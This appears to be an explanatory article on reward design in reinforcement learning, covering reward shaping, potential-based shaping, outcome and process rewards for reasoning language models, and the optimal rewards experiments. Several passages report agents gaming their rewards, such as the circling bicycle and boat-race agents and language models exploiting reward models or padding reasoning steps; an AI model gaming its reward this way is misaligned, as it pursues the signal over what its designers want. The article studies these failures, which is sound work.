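# Learned intrinsic rewards and the optimal rewards framework in reinforcement learning

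## Reinforcement learning, rewards and the reward designer's problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. Its only evidence of how well it is doing is a stream of numbers called rewards. In most applications, an engineer writes by hand the rule that produces these numbers. A line of research that began with *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) automates part of that work. The engineer states the goal in one reward function, and an optimisation procedure searches for a second, called a learned intrinsic reward, from which the agent can learn to do well on the first. The best such function for a given agent and environment is called the optimal reward.

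### The basic terms

A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a floor divided into a three-by-three grid of squares, with a charging dock in the top-right corner. The robot is the *agent*, and the floor, walls and dock make up the *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the current *state*, here the square it is on, and chooses an *action* (up, down, left or right). If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. The environment then supplies a new state and a reward, which in this example is 1 for arriving at the dock and 0 otherwise. An *episode* ends when the robot reaches the dock or has made a hundred moves, and the robot then returns to its starting corner.

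A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general it gives, for every state, a probability for each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, and most work discounts it, so that later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the return from step t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The shortest route to the dock takes four moves, so the reward of 1 arrives on the fourth. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9³, or 0.729. A six-move route returns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Shorter routes are worth more only because of the discount, since the reward function does not include distance.

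The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. If the robot always takes a shortest route, the starting square has a value of 0.729, and the values along the way rise to 0.81, 0.9 and then 1 on the square next to the dock. If it picks among the four moves at random, the starting square has a value of only about 0.20. An *optimal policy* is one whose value is as high as possible in every state. The agent has no map, so it must find an optimal policy from experience.

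### How rewards become behaviour

Q-learning, which Watkins devised in 1989, works with a table. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, it changes that one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) ]

Here b ranges over the actions open to the agent in s′, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one in the brackets. Suppose the table starts at zero and α is 0.5. The first time the robot steps into the dock, the entry for that last move rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes. On the next run along the same route, the entry for the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The information travels back one square per run, so the entry for the first of the four moves stays at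 zero until the fourth success. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that such a table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. They acknowledge that the last condition is strong, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with a weaker one under the stochastic conditions of their theorem. The theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes.

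Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, which might be one number per square and action on the small floor or the weights of a neural network in a larger problem, and J(θ) is the expected return from the start. Its gradient, the direction in which small changes to θ raise J fastest, is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

where π(a | s; θ) is the probability of action a in state s, and E is the average over episodes. The term ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable, so each action gets a push in proportion to the return that followed it. The agent runs some episodes, estimates the average from them and moves θ a small step that way. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from Gₜ, such as the average of past returns, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the estimates much less noisy.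 A successful run earns credit for all its actions at once, pointless detours included, and it takes many runs for the detours to wash out.

Neither method learns anything until a reward arrives. A Q-learner whose table is all zeros keeps computing zeros, and a policy-gradient learner multiplies every gradient by a return of zero, so its policy doesn't change. Reinforcement learning can handle late rewards well. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that many algorithms learn to predict the return and then treat a rise in the prediction as a reward, much as an animal comes to work for a signal that has regularly preceded food. But until the robot has found the dock at least once, its value estimates hold no information about where the dock is.

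### Evaluation and guidance

The designer uses the reward of 1 at the dock to score the robot, and the learning algorithm uses it to change the robot's behaviour. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these roles evaluation and guidance, and argue that conventional reinforcement learning confounds them by using the designer's objective reward for both. In their formalism, an agent acting in an environment produces a history of observations and actions. The designer averages the objective reward over that history to measure how good the behaviour was. The agent may learn from a different function of the same history, and nothing in the Q-learning update or the policy-gradient formula requires the two functions to match.

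On the nine-square floor, the robot could receive 1 at the dock plus a small bonus for entering squares it has seldom visited. Q-learning would use the sum as its reward. The designer would still count only arrivals at the dock, and would judge the bonus by whether the robot arrives sooner or more often when it learns with the bonus than without it. Bratman and colleagues built some of the guiding rewards in their experiments from similar features, such as how rarely or how long ago something had occurred.

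Using one reward function both to express the goal and to train the agent is natural, because the field rests on the reward hypothesis, which says that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* studies this assumption through a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. The paper separates how Alice thinks of the task from the reward she uses to get Bob to do it. Even if the hypothesis holds and some reward function captures what Alice wants, Bob may not learn fastest from that function, or learn from it at all.

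In biology, evolutionary success and what animals find rewarding have never been the same thing. Barto takes up a question from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels: if evolutionary success is measured by successful descendants, why do people have utility for anything else? Part of the answer is that no animal can observe its own lifetime reproductive success in time to learn from it. Instead, it has tastes and urges that tracked that success tolerably well for its ancestors.

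### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

In work on learned rewards, the designer uses the *extrinsic reward* to define the objective and judge the agent. It is also called the objective reward, the task reward or, in evolutionary settings, fitness. An *intrinsic reward* is built by a person or learned by an algorithm to guide the agent's learning. The agent may learn from the intrinsic reward alone or from the sum of the two rewards. The bonus for seldom-visited squares and a hand-written bonus for getting closer to the dock are both intrinsic in this sense.

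Psychologists use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" differently. Barto reports that, for them, extrinsic motivation is doing something for an externally supplied reward, such as a prize or a well-paid job, and intrinsic motivation is doing it because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The idea of intrinsic motivation grew out of animal experiments whose results were hard to reconcile with Clark Hull's theory that all behaviour derives from bodily needs like hunger and thirst. Around 1950 Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without being offered food or water, and other researchers found that hungry rats would, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat. Daniel Berlyne later proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity make an experience rewarding in itself, with moderate novelty preferable to extreme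 novelty. Computer scientists borrowed freely from his list, which is probably why many readers take "intrinsic reward" to be another name for curiosity, although curiosity is only one of many kinds of intrinsic reward.

Barto places extrinsic and intrinsic rewards on a continuum rather than dividing them by whether they come from outside or inside the organism. Eating affects reproductive success directly and play only very indirectly, with no sharp line between them. He rejects the division by location because every reward signal arises inside the organism. A pat on the head, for example, becomes a reward signal only after the animal's nervous system has processed it. Curiosity, in turn, usually needs an outside object to trigger it. Barto defines the learning agent as only the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, and the component that computes the reward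 is another part of the same body.

Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, define extrinsic reward as specific to one problem and intrinsic reward as designed to help with a wide class of problems. By that definition, the bonus for getting closer to the dock is extrinsic, since it is useless for any other task. If rewards are instead defined by their role, a reward is extrinsic when the designer counts it in scoring the agent, so the bonus is intrinsic. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the whole subject "murky and controversial", which seems fair, but the definition by role is at least easy to apply.

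### The twenty-step corridor

In another example, an agent must take 20 correct steps to reach the far end of a corridor. At each step it chooses between two actions, one right and one wrong, and a wrong choice ends the episode. The extrinsic reward is 1 at the far end and 0 everywhere else. This is a *sparse reward*, meaning that it is zero on almost every step and an untrained agent rarely or never receives a nonzero reward.

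An untrained agent can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The average episode lasts roughly two steps, so the agent should need around two million actions to reach its first success. Even after a million episodes, there is a 39 per cent chance that it has never seen the reward. Each extra step in the corridor doubles the expected wait. The agent learns nothing useful from its failures, because it receives the same zero whether it goes wrong on step 1 or step 19.

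A Q-learner still needs many more episodes after its first success. Suppose it always takes the action with the higher entry in its table and guesses when the entries are equal. After one success it has learned only the last of the 20 choices. To learn the choice before that, it must guess the other 19 correctly, which takes another 524,288 episodes on average. The next choice back takes 262,144, and so on. Including the first success, it needs about 2.1 million episodes before the right action has the higher entry at every step. A policy-gradient learner credits all 20 choices at the first success, so it avoids many of the roughly one million episodes that the Q-learner needs afterwards. But if that one update raises the probability of each right choice from 0.50 to 0.55, the chance of repeating the success in the next episode is still only about one in 156,000.

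If the designer instead gives a reward of 0.05 for every correct step, the Q-learner needs, on average, one failed guess per choice and first reaches the end in about its 21st episode. Changing the reward improves performance by a factor of 50,000 with the same learning algorithm.

A designer who can write this reward already knows the right action at every step and doesn't need a learner. In problems worth giving to an agent, designers have vaguer knowledge, such as that the dock is somewhere to the upper right or that a chess player with more pieces tends to win. A dense reward written by hand from such knowledge is called a *heuristic reward*, and it may teach something other than the task. If the robot gets a bonus for each move toward the dock and no reward for moves away, it can collect more by stepping back and forth than by arriving. Barto and Şimşek warned more generally that an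 added reward in effect redefines the problem, and that the agent may pursue it at the expense of its intended task. They suggested making such rewards fade with time or confining them to an early developmental phase. Both remedies help only if the designer can tell when the agent no longer needs the added reward.

So the designer can keep the sparse reward and wait, perhaps for longer than is practical, or write a denser one and risk getting an agent that is good at the wrong thing. In practice, most people choose the denser reward and then revise it repeatedly. Kenji Doya remarked in 2007 that designing rewards takes "a lot of trial and error", and *The Reward Problem* (2024) quotes him to show how old the difficulty is. The designer typically trains an agent on a candidate reward, watches what it does, judges the result by a separate standard, edits the reward and trains again. The standard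 that evaluates the agent is therefore different from the reward that guides it, and the designer searches for a good reward by hand.

The third option is to learn the guiding reward. The designer keeps the sparse extrinsic reward as the measure of success but no longer writes the intrinsic reward by hand. An *inner loop* trains the agent on the current intrinsic reward, with Q-learning, a policy gradient or some other method. An *outer loop* measures the agent's extrinsic return and changes the intrinsic reward to increase it. This can take a lot of computation, since in the simplest version every candidate reward requires a training run, and Bratman and colleagues object that earlier work did not account for the resources the search uses. But the designer no longer has to guess which hints will help. In the corridor, the outer loop would keep or drop a bonus for each step depending on how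 often agents trained with it reached the end.

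## How hand-designed rewards distort what an agent learns

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A bicycle can't reverse, so a circle is the easiest way to approach the same place repeatedly. If the goal is far away, the agent is rewarded for 40 to 100 metres of approach on each lap and is not punished for riding back.

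OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. It used the game's score as the reward, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

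In the bicycle experiment, the designers added a bonus to help the agent learn. In the boat race, OpenAI added no bonus and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) still treats the boat as the same kind of failure, in which the reward for hitting targets was a bonus meant to help but changed which behaviour was best. That reading holds only if finishing the race has its own reward. If the score is the whole objective, circling the lagoon is a good solution, and the designer has to correct the objective rather than choose a safe bonus.

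### Five steps from a goal

Suppose an agent stands five steps from a goal worth 10. The designer adds a heuristic reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping away, and the episode ends when the agent arrives. The discount factor γ is 0.99. If the agent walks straight to the goal, it collects five bonuses and receives the 10 on its fifth step:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + 10γ⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5

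If it steps forward and back for ever, it collects a bonus on every second step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 50.3

The agent can collect any number of bonuses of 1, so they can outweigh a goal worth 10 even though five of them would not. The agent that moves back and forth passes the direct walk's total on its 33rd step. It could earn slightly more, about 51.7, by walking to the last square before the goal and moving back and forth there. Q-learning with enough exploration would converge to that policy, so a better learning algorithm would only find the wrong behaviour more reliably.

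The designer could raise the goal's reward, but it would have to be about 49 to make entering the goal the best choice, or nearly 500 if the discount factor were 0.999. The designer could instead lower the discount factor below roughly 0.96, which would make the direct walk worth more than stepping back and forth from the start. Both fixes depend on numbers unrelated to what the designer wants, and in a larger environment the designer may not know which loops to check.

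A better fix is to subtract 1 for each step away. Each round trip of the loop then earns 1 and loses only 0.99, because the penalty comes one step after the bonus and is discounted. Over an infinite future, this adds up to about 0.5.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

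F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state of higher potential and loses reward by moving to a state of lower potential. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. These cancellations make the sum telescope, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀).

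That total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's value from a given state changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because agents seldom find an exact optimum.

In the five-step example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back gives −0.95. Over an infinite future, the discounted shaping rewards total exactly 5 whether the agent repeats this loop, walks directly to the goal, or stands still at the start and receives 0.05 per step.

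| What the agent does | Goal reward only | With +1 per step closer | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Steps back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stands still for ever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

With shaping, the walk beats the loop by 9.6, the same margin as with the goal reward alone.

The state that ends an episode must have a potential of zero, because no later step cancels the last term of the sum. If the designer lowered every potential in the example by 20, including the goal's, the walk would be worth about 15.6 and the loop 25, so the agent would get more reward by avoiding the goal.

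Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer can assume something more about the environment, any change to the reward that is not potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them. A bonus that is not potential-based can still be harmless in a particular problem, but the bicycle bonus did harm, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards of this kind.

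### Shaping as a different starting table

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for Q-learning the whole effect of a potential is to change the agent's initial estimates. He compared two learners. The first starts with a table Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards. The second receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both have the same experience, moving from s to s′ with reward r. Q-learning changes an entry in proportion to its error, which for the first learner is

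r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's entries are higher by the potential of the state they belong to, so its error is

r + γ maxᵦ [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both tables therefore change by the same amount at every step, and they always differ by exactly Φ(s). Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between entries for the same state. Adding Φ(s) to all of those entries doesn't change the differences, so under these rules the two learners choose each action with the same probability throughout training.

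Wiewiora concluded that when a problem is small enough for a table of values, designers should initialize the table with the potentials and leave the reward unchanged. He thought shaping might still offer something extra when states are continuous and no such table exists.

His result also means that earlier findings about initial estimates apply to shaping. If the table starts below the true values, a Q-learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal. In environments without randomness, starting the table too high reduces this to polynomial time, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to others. A potential can therefore satisfy the theorem and still slow learning.

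In the five-step example, suppose there is a wall behind the starting square, so that a step backwards leaves the agent where it is, and the table starts at zero. With minus the distance as the potential, bumping into the wall earns 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05. This raises the entry for stepping backwards above the untried entry for stepping forwards. If an agent that always picks the higher entry tries stepping backwards first, it will bump into the wall for ever and never learn that walking to the goal is still optimal, with a return of 14.6 against 5 for staying at the wall.

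If the designer adds 10 to the potential of every square except the goal, the same bump incurs a penalty of 0.05 and the agent tries the other direction. Müller and Kudenko (2025) study more generally how the effectiveness of shaping depends on initial Q-values and external rewards. They derive how a simple shift of the potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences the potential encodes.

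### What the theorem leaves to the designer

The theorem permits any potential and does not specify which one to choose. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the optimal value function. The shaped problem then has an optimal value of zero in every state, and learning is easy because the agent can tell good actions from bad ones by their immediate expected reward.

In practice, the designer doesn't have the optimal value function and has to estimate it. In one gridworld, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. In another, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential combined the number of flags already collected with an estimate of the steps needed. Both are sensible guesses that rely on knowing where the goal is, how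 reliable the moves are or what the subgoals are. In a maze, a potential based on straight-line distance can lead the agent into a dead end, and the agent then has to unlearn that guidance before it finds the way round.

Preserving the optimal policy does not help an agent that cannot find it. The proof compares returns over an unlimited future, but an agent that plans only three steps ahead compares sums that still include the term γ³Φ(s₃). Its choice therefore depends on the potential of the states it can reach in those steps. A good potential may lead it toward a goal beyond its planning horizon, but a poor one may make it choose worse than it would without shaping.

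Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates the question of when a solution to the shaped problem also solves the original from the question of when the shaped problem is easier to solve. Theory has established answers to the first, but results on the second are more limited and apply to particular constructions. The second question surely matters more to a designer with a fixed training budget. The classical guarantee that a solution carries over to the original problem assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Later theory extends it to potentials that change over time, but Bahrpeyma finds little direct guidance on how a changing signal interacts with neural networks and stored experience.

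Evidence from large problems is mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* finds that a humanoid robot learns only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. However, the results were much less sensitive to how large the designer made the potential-based terms. This helps someone tuning a dozen reward terms by hand, although it is a more modest benefit than one might expect from the theorem.

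### Outcome and process rewards for language models

Designers who train language models to reason also choose between a sparse reward and a denser one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of one. When the model finishes, a program called a verifier checks the final answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Every earlier token gets a reward of 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they call the reward for the final answer an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* is denser because it scores the intermediate steps of the reasoning.

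DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied mainly on outcome rewards for its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. For R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, the company rewarded the model for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between designated tags. It decided against learned reward models because R1-Zero could exploit them in large-scale training and retraining them would take extra resources. The company also found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning or to judge whether a step was correct.

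R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Such a sparse reward was enough largely because the model already solved about one problem in six before this training. On problems that a model almost never solves, the outcome reward would be as uninformative as the reward at the end of the twenty-step corridor.

The case for process rewards rests on this lack of information. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to produce and scale well wherever a verifier exists, but they don't identify the step that caused success or failure. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that a model trained only on outcomes can learn shortcuts, such as memorised patterns, that produce right answers without sound reasoning. Scoring steps has some experimental support. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) cites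 2022 work by Uesato and colleagues in which process supervision reduced reasoning errors compared with training on outcomes alone.

The objection is that the step scores usually come from another neural network. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such networks, called process reward models, as potentially biased, miscalibrated and exploitable, while an outcome reward is hard to exploit if the verifier is trustworthy. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the scores can favour reasoning that is fluent at each step but ends in a wrong answer.

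Adding up step scores can make this worse. Suppose a process reward model gives each plausible step a score between 0 and 1, and the training reward is the sum of the scores plus 1 for a correct answer. A wrong answer with ten steps scored at 0.8 each earns 8, while a correct answer with five steps scored at 0.9 each earns 5.5. The model earns more reward by writing more steps, much as the bicycle agent did by riding more laps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* warns that process feedback can produce overly long reasoning when nothing limits it.

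One remedy is to use the verifier to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the step scores only for finer distinctions. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes PROGRS, which treats the step scores as relative preferences among answers with the same outcome. A fluent wrong answer can then rank above other wrong answers without earning an absolute reward for its fluency. The designer still has to choose how much weight to give the step scores, unless an algorithm learns it.

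Designers can also influence the reasoning without scoring its steps. Ayoub and colleagues kept the binary outcome reward but discounted it by the number of reasoning tokens, so a correct answer received more reward if the reasoning was shorter. They left the format reward undiscounted to keep the incentive for well-structured answers. On GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, they report substantially shorter responses with the same accuracy as undiscounted training. They matched the total number of training tokens across methods, so the discounted runs generated more answers during training.

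Even this change can alter which behaviour is best. A policy that is always right on its third step has a discounted value of γ², while one that is right 90 per cent of the time on its second step has a value of 0.9γ, so the less accurate policy has the higher value whenever γ is below 0.9. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 selects the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful answers. How close it must be depends on the problem and the available policies.

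Some recent process rewards are closer to the potentials of Ng and colleagues. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) surveys methods that estimate the probability of eventual success from a partly finished solution and use it as a signal of progress. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0 and no discounting, that probability is the value function of the current policy. If each step earned the change in a fixed estimate of it, the rewards would telescope, so extra steps would not increase the total. If each step earned the estimate itself, extra steps could increase the total.

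Estimating the probability takes many attempts from the same intermediate point. A language model can restart from a half-written solution as often as the computing budget allows, but a robot that has dropped a cup can't return at will to the moment before it fell. For this reason, *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* describes these methods as generally unusable in robotics.

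## The optimal rewards framework and its first experiments, 2009 to 2010

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, but the designer still has to guess a good potential. In 2009, Singh and colleagues instead judged a reward function by the fitness an agent achieves over a lifetime of learning from it. For an engineer, fitness is the extrinsic return over that lifetime.

### The definition

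The optimal reward r∗ is the solution to a search problem. With the symbols slightly changed, Singh and colleagues wrote it in 2010 as

r∗ = arg max over r in R of E[ F(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, the algorithm's settings and the agent's way of representing states. R is the set of candidate reward functions. M is one environment from a distribution P, which might consist of floors with the dock in different corners. A(r) is the agent when it learns from r, and h is the history of observations and actions it produces in M over its whole life. F turns that history into a single number, the fitness. E averages over the choice of environment and chance events during the life, and r∗ is the member of R with the highest average fitness.

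F evaluates the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes. If lives are short, a reward function that quickly leads the agent to a decent policy can score higher under F than one that would eventually lead to a perfect policy. The agent may discount future rewards while it learns, but F does not use the agent's discount factor.

A *fitness-based reward* is the extrinsic reward in a form that a learner can use. If F counts meals, for example, this reward might be 1 for each meal and 0 otherwise. The 2010 version of the framework requires R to contain such a reward.

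In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) restated the definition for a designer who builds one agent for one environment. The two versions are equivalent because a distribution over environments can be treated as a single environment that starts with a random draw from that distribution.

### Two nested searches

To evaluate a candidate reward, Singh and colleagues sampled an environment, reset the agent's Q-table, ran the agent for a complete life and recorded its fitness. They repeated this over many environments and averaged the fitness. They also tried each candidate with several learning rates and exploration rates, and scored it by its best average.

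The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a value function for one environment. It can therefore exploit anything that stays the same throughout one life, such as which corner the dock is in. The outer search compares reward functions by their average results over many environments. The dock's position varies between environments, so a reward for entering the top-right corner would help in some lives and hurt in others, while a reward for trying corners in general could help in all of them. The outer search also adapts the reward to the agent, which is the same in every life.

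In biological terms, the outer search finds primary rewards, which evolution has hard-wired. The inner search finds secondary rewards, which an animal learns to value because they predict primary ones.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had already combined learning and evolution in a simulated world to find out whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than those with only one. *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may be able to turn what an individual senses into a reinforcement signal that the individual generates for itself. Such a signal could help because selection yields only one number per life, the count of offspring, while the senses supply a great deal of information that bears only indirectly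 on how well the individual is doing. According to the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues, Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards directly and had no general theory of what makes a reward good.

### Hungry-Thirsty

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions vary between environments but stay fixed throughout a life. The agent can move in four directions, eat, or drink. After eating, it is not hungry for one step. After drinking, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. If it tries to eat while thirsty, it fails.

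Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and water adds nothing to it directly. The agent is a Q-learner that observes its position, hunger and thirst, and it lives for 75,000 steps. A candidate reward assigns one number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates, and this one came out best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
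|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The search had found a reward that depends on thirst. An agent with this reward receives more of it as soon as it drinks, even though drinking does not itself increase fitness. An agent with a fitness-based reward can learn to value water only after the value of eating has spread back through its table from the food to the water, much as it did in the twenty-step corridor.

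The size of the reward for drinking matters a great deal. Singh and colleagues defined the thirst penalty as the difference between the two hungry entries, here 0.04. For each possible penalty, they plotted the best fitness that any reward with that penalty achieved. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value beat the best fitness-based reward, whose penalty is zero by definition. Some other rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the agent was thirsty far less of the time but didn't eat often enough.

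The lower row of the table is odd because it gives twice as much reward for being thirsty after a meal as for not being thirsty. This is probably an accident of the search. The agent can be thirsty and not hungry only if thirst returns on the same step that it eats, which happens at about one meal in ten. Cutting that entry from 1.0 to 0.5 would lower the average reward per meal only from 0.55 to 0.50, so it would hardly affect fitness.

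Each agent still had to learn where food and water were in its own environment. One agent that Singh and colleagues examined had learned to go back and forth between the two along the connecting corridor, but had learned little about the rooms it had no reason to visit.

### Boxes

The second experiment uses the same grid, with a box in each of two corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. The food in a closed box escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent must eat on the step after it opens the box. Each meal adds one to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

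Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 rewards that depended on the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, but not on its location. In the *constant* condition, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the *step* condition, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food at all during the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues listed the winning values in 2010:

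| Condition and reward | Satiated, both boxes open | Satiated, one box open | Hungry, a box half-open | Hungry, no box half-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, best | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.2 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| Constant, best fitness-based | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Step, best | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Step, best fitness-based | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

In the first half of the step condition, an agent with the fitness-based reward receives −0.01 on every step whatever it does, so opening a box is rewarded no more than walking into a wall. With the best reward, a half-open box raises the agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01. The agent therefore learns the way to the boxes and how to open them before any food appears, and its fitness rises at a nearly constant rate as soon as food does appear. With the fitness-based reward, fitness rises slowly at first because the agent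 still has to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

In the first half of its life, an agent has no evidence that boxes will be useful. That evidence came from the second half of other agents' lives, which the outer search had scored. A potential-based bonus for opening boxes would have helped only if it lasted through the 10,000 steps without food, but the 2010 article points out that the influence of such bonuses disappears with continued learning.

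The best reward is also higher for eating when both boxes are open. On average, an open box takes ten steps to close and the walk between boxes takes fewer than ten, so in most environments an agent eats more by alternating between boxes than by waiting at one. Agents with the best reward learned to alternate, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box until it closed.

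### How much of the gain comes from optimism

In both experiments, part of the gain comes from optimistic initial Q-values. The agent's Q-table starts within 0.001 of zero. If every hungry step has a reward of −0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, staying hungry forever has a value of −0.05 / (1 − 0.99), or −5. Zero is then a very optimistic estimate, so the agent explores systematically, as it would if the designer had set its initial Q-values too high.

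A reward of zero for every hungry step can't make the agent optimistic. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the best reward of that form did very poorly in Hungry-Thirsty. They therefore compared the best overall reward with a stronger baseline, the best reward that gives one value to steps that raise fitness and any other value to the rest. In Boxes, this baseline gives hungry steps a small negative value, so it also makes the agent optimistic. The best overall reward still did better than the baseline in both experiments.

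Sorg controlled for optimism more directly in an environment called Fish-or-Bait. The agent scores 0.04 for eating a worm and 1.0 for eating a fish, but it can catch a fish only by carrying an uneaten worm across the grid. Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward for each lifetime. For comparison, he added a constant to the designer's reward at every step and chose the best constant for each lifetime. The constant doesn't alter the designer's preferences, but it makes the agent's initial value estimates, which are all zero, optimistic or pessimistic.

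The optimal reward did better at every lifetime length. Its advantage was small up to 25,000 steps, jumped at 26,000 and settled at about 450 points after 40,000. Learning to fish took about 12,000 steps. Agents with the optimal reward switched from worms to fish when their lifetimes were at least 26,000 steps long, while agents with the designer's shifted reward switched only when lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

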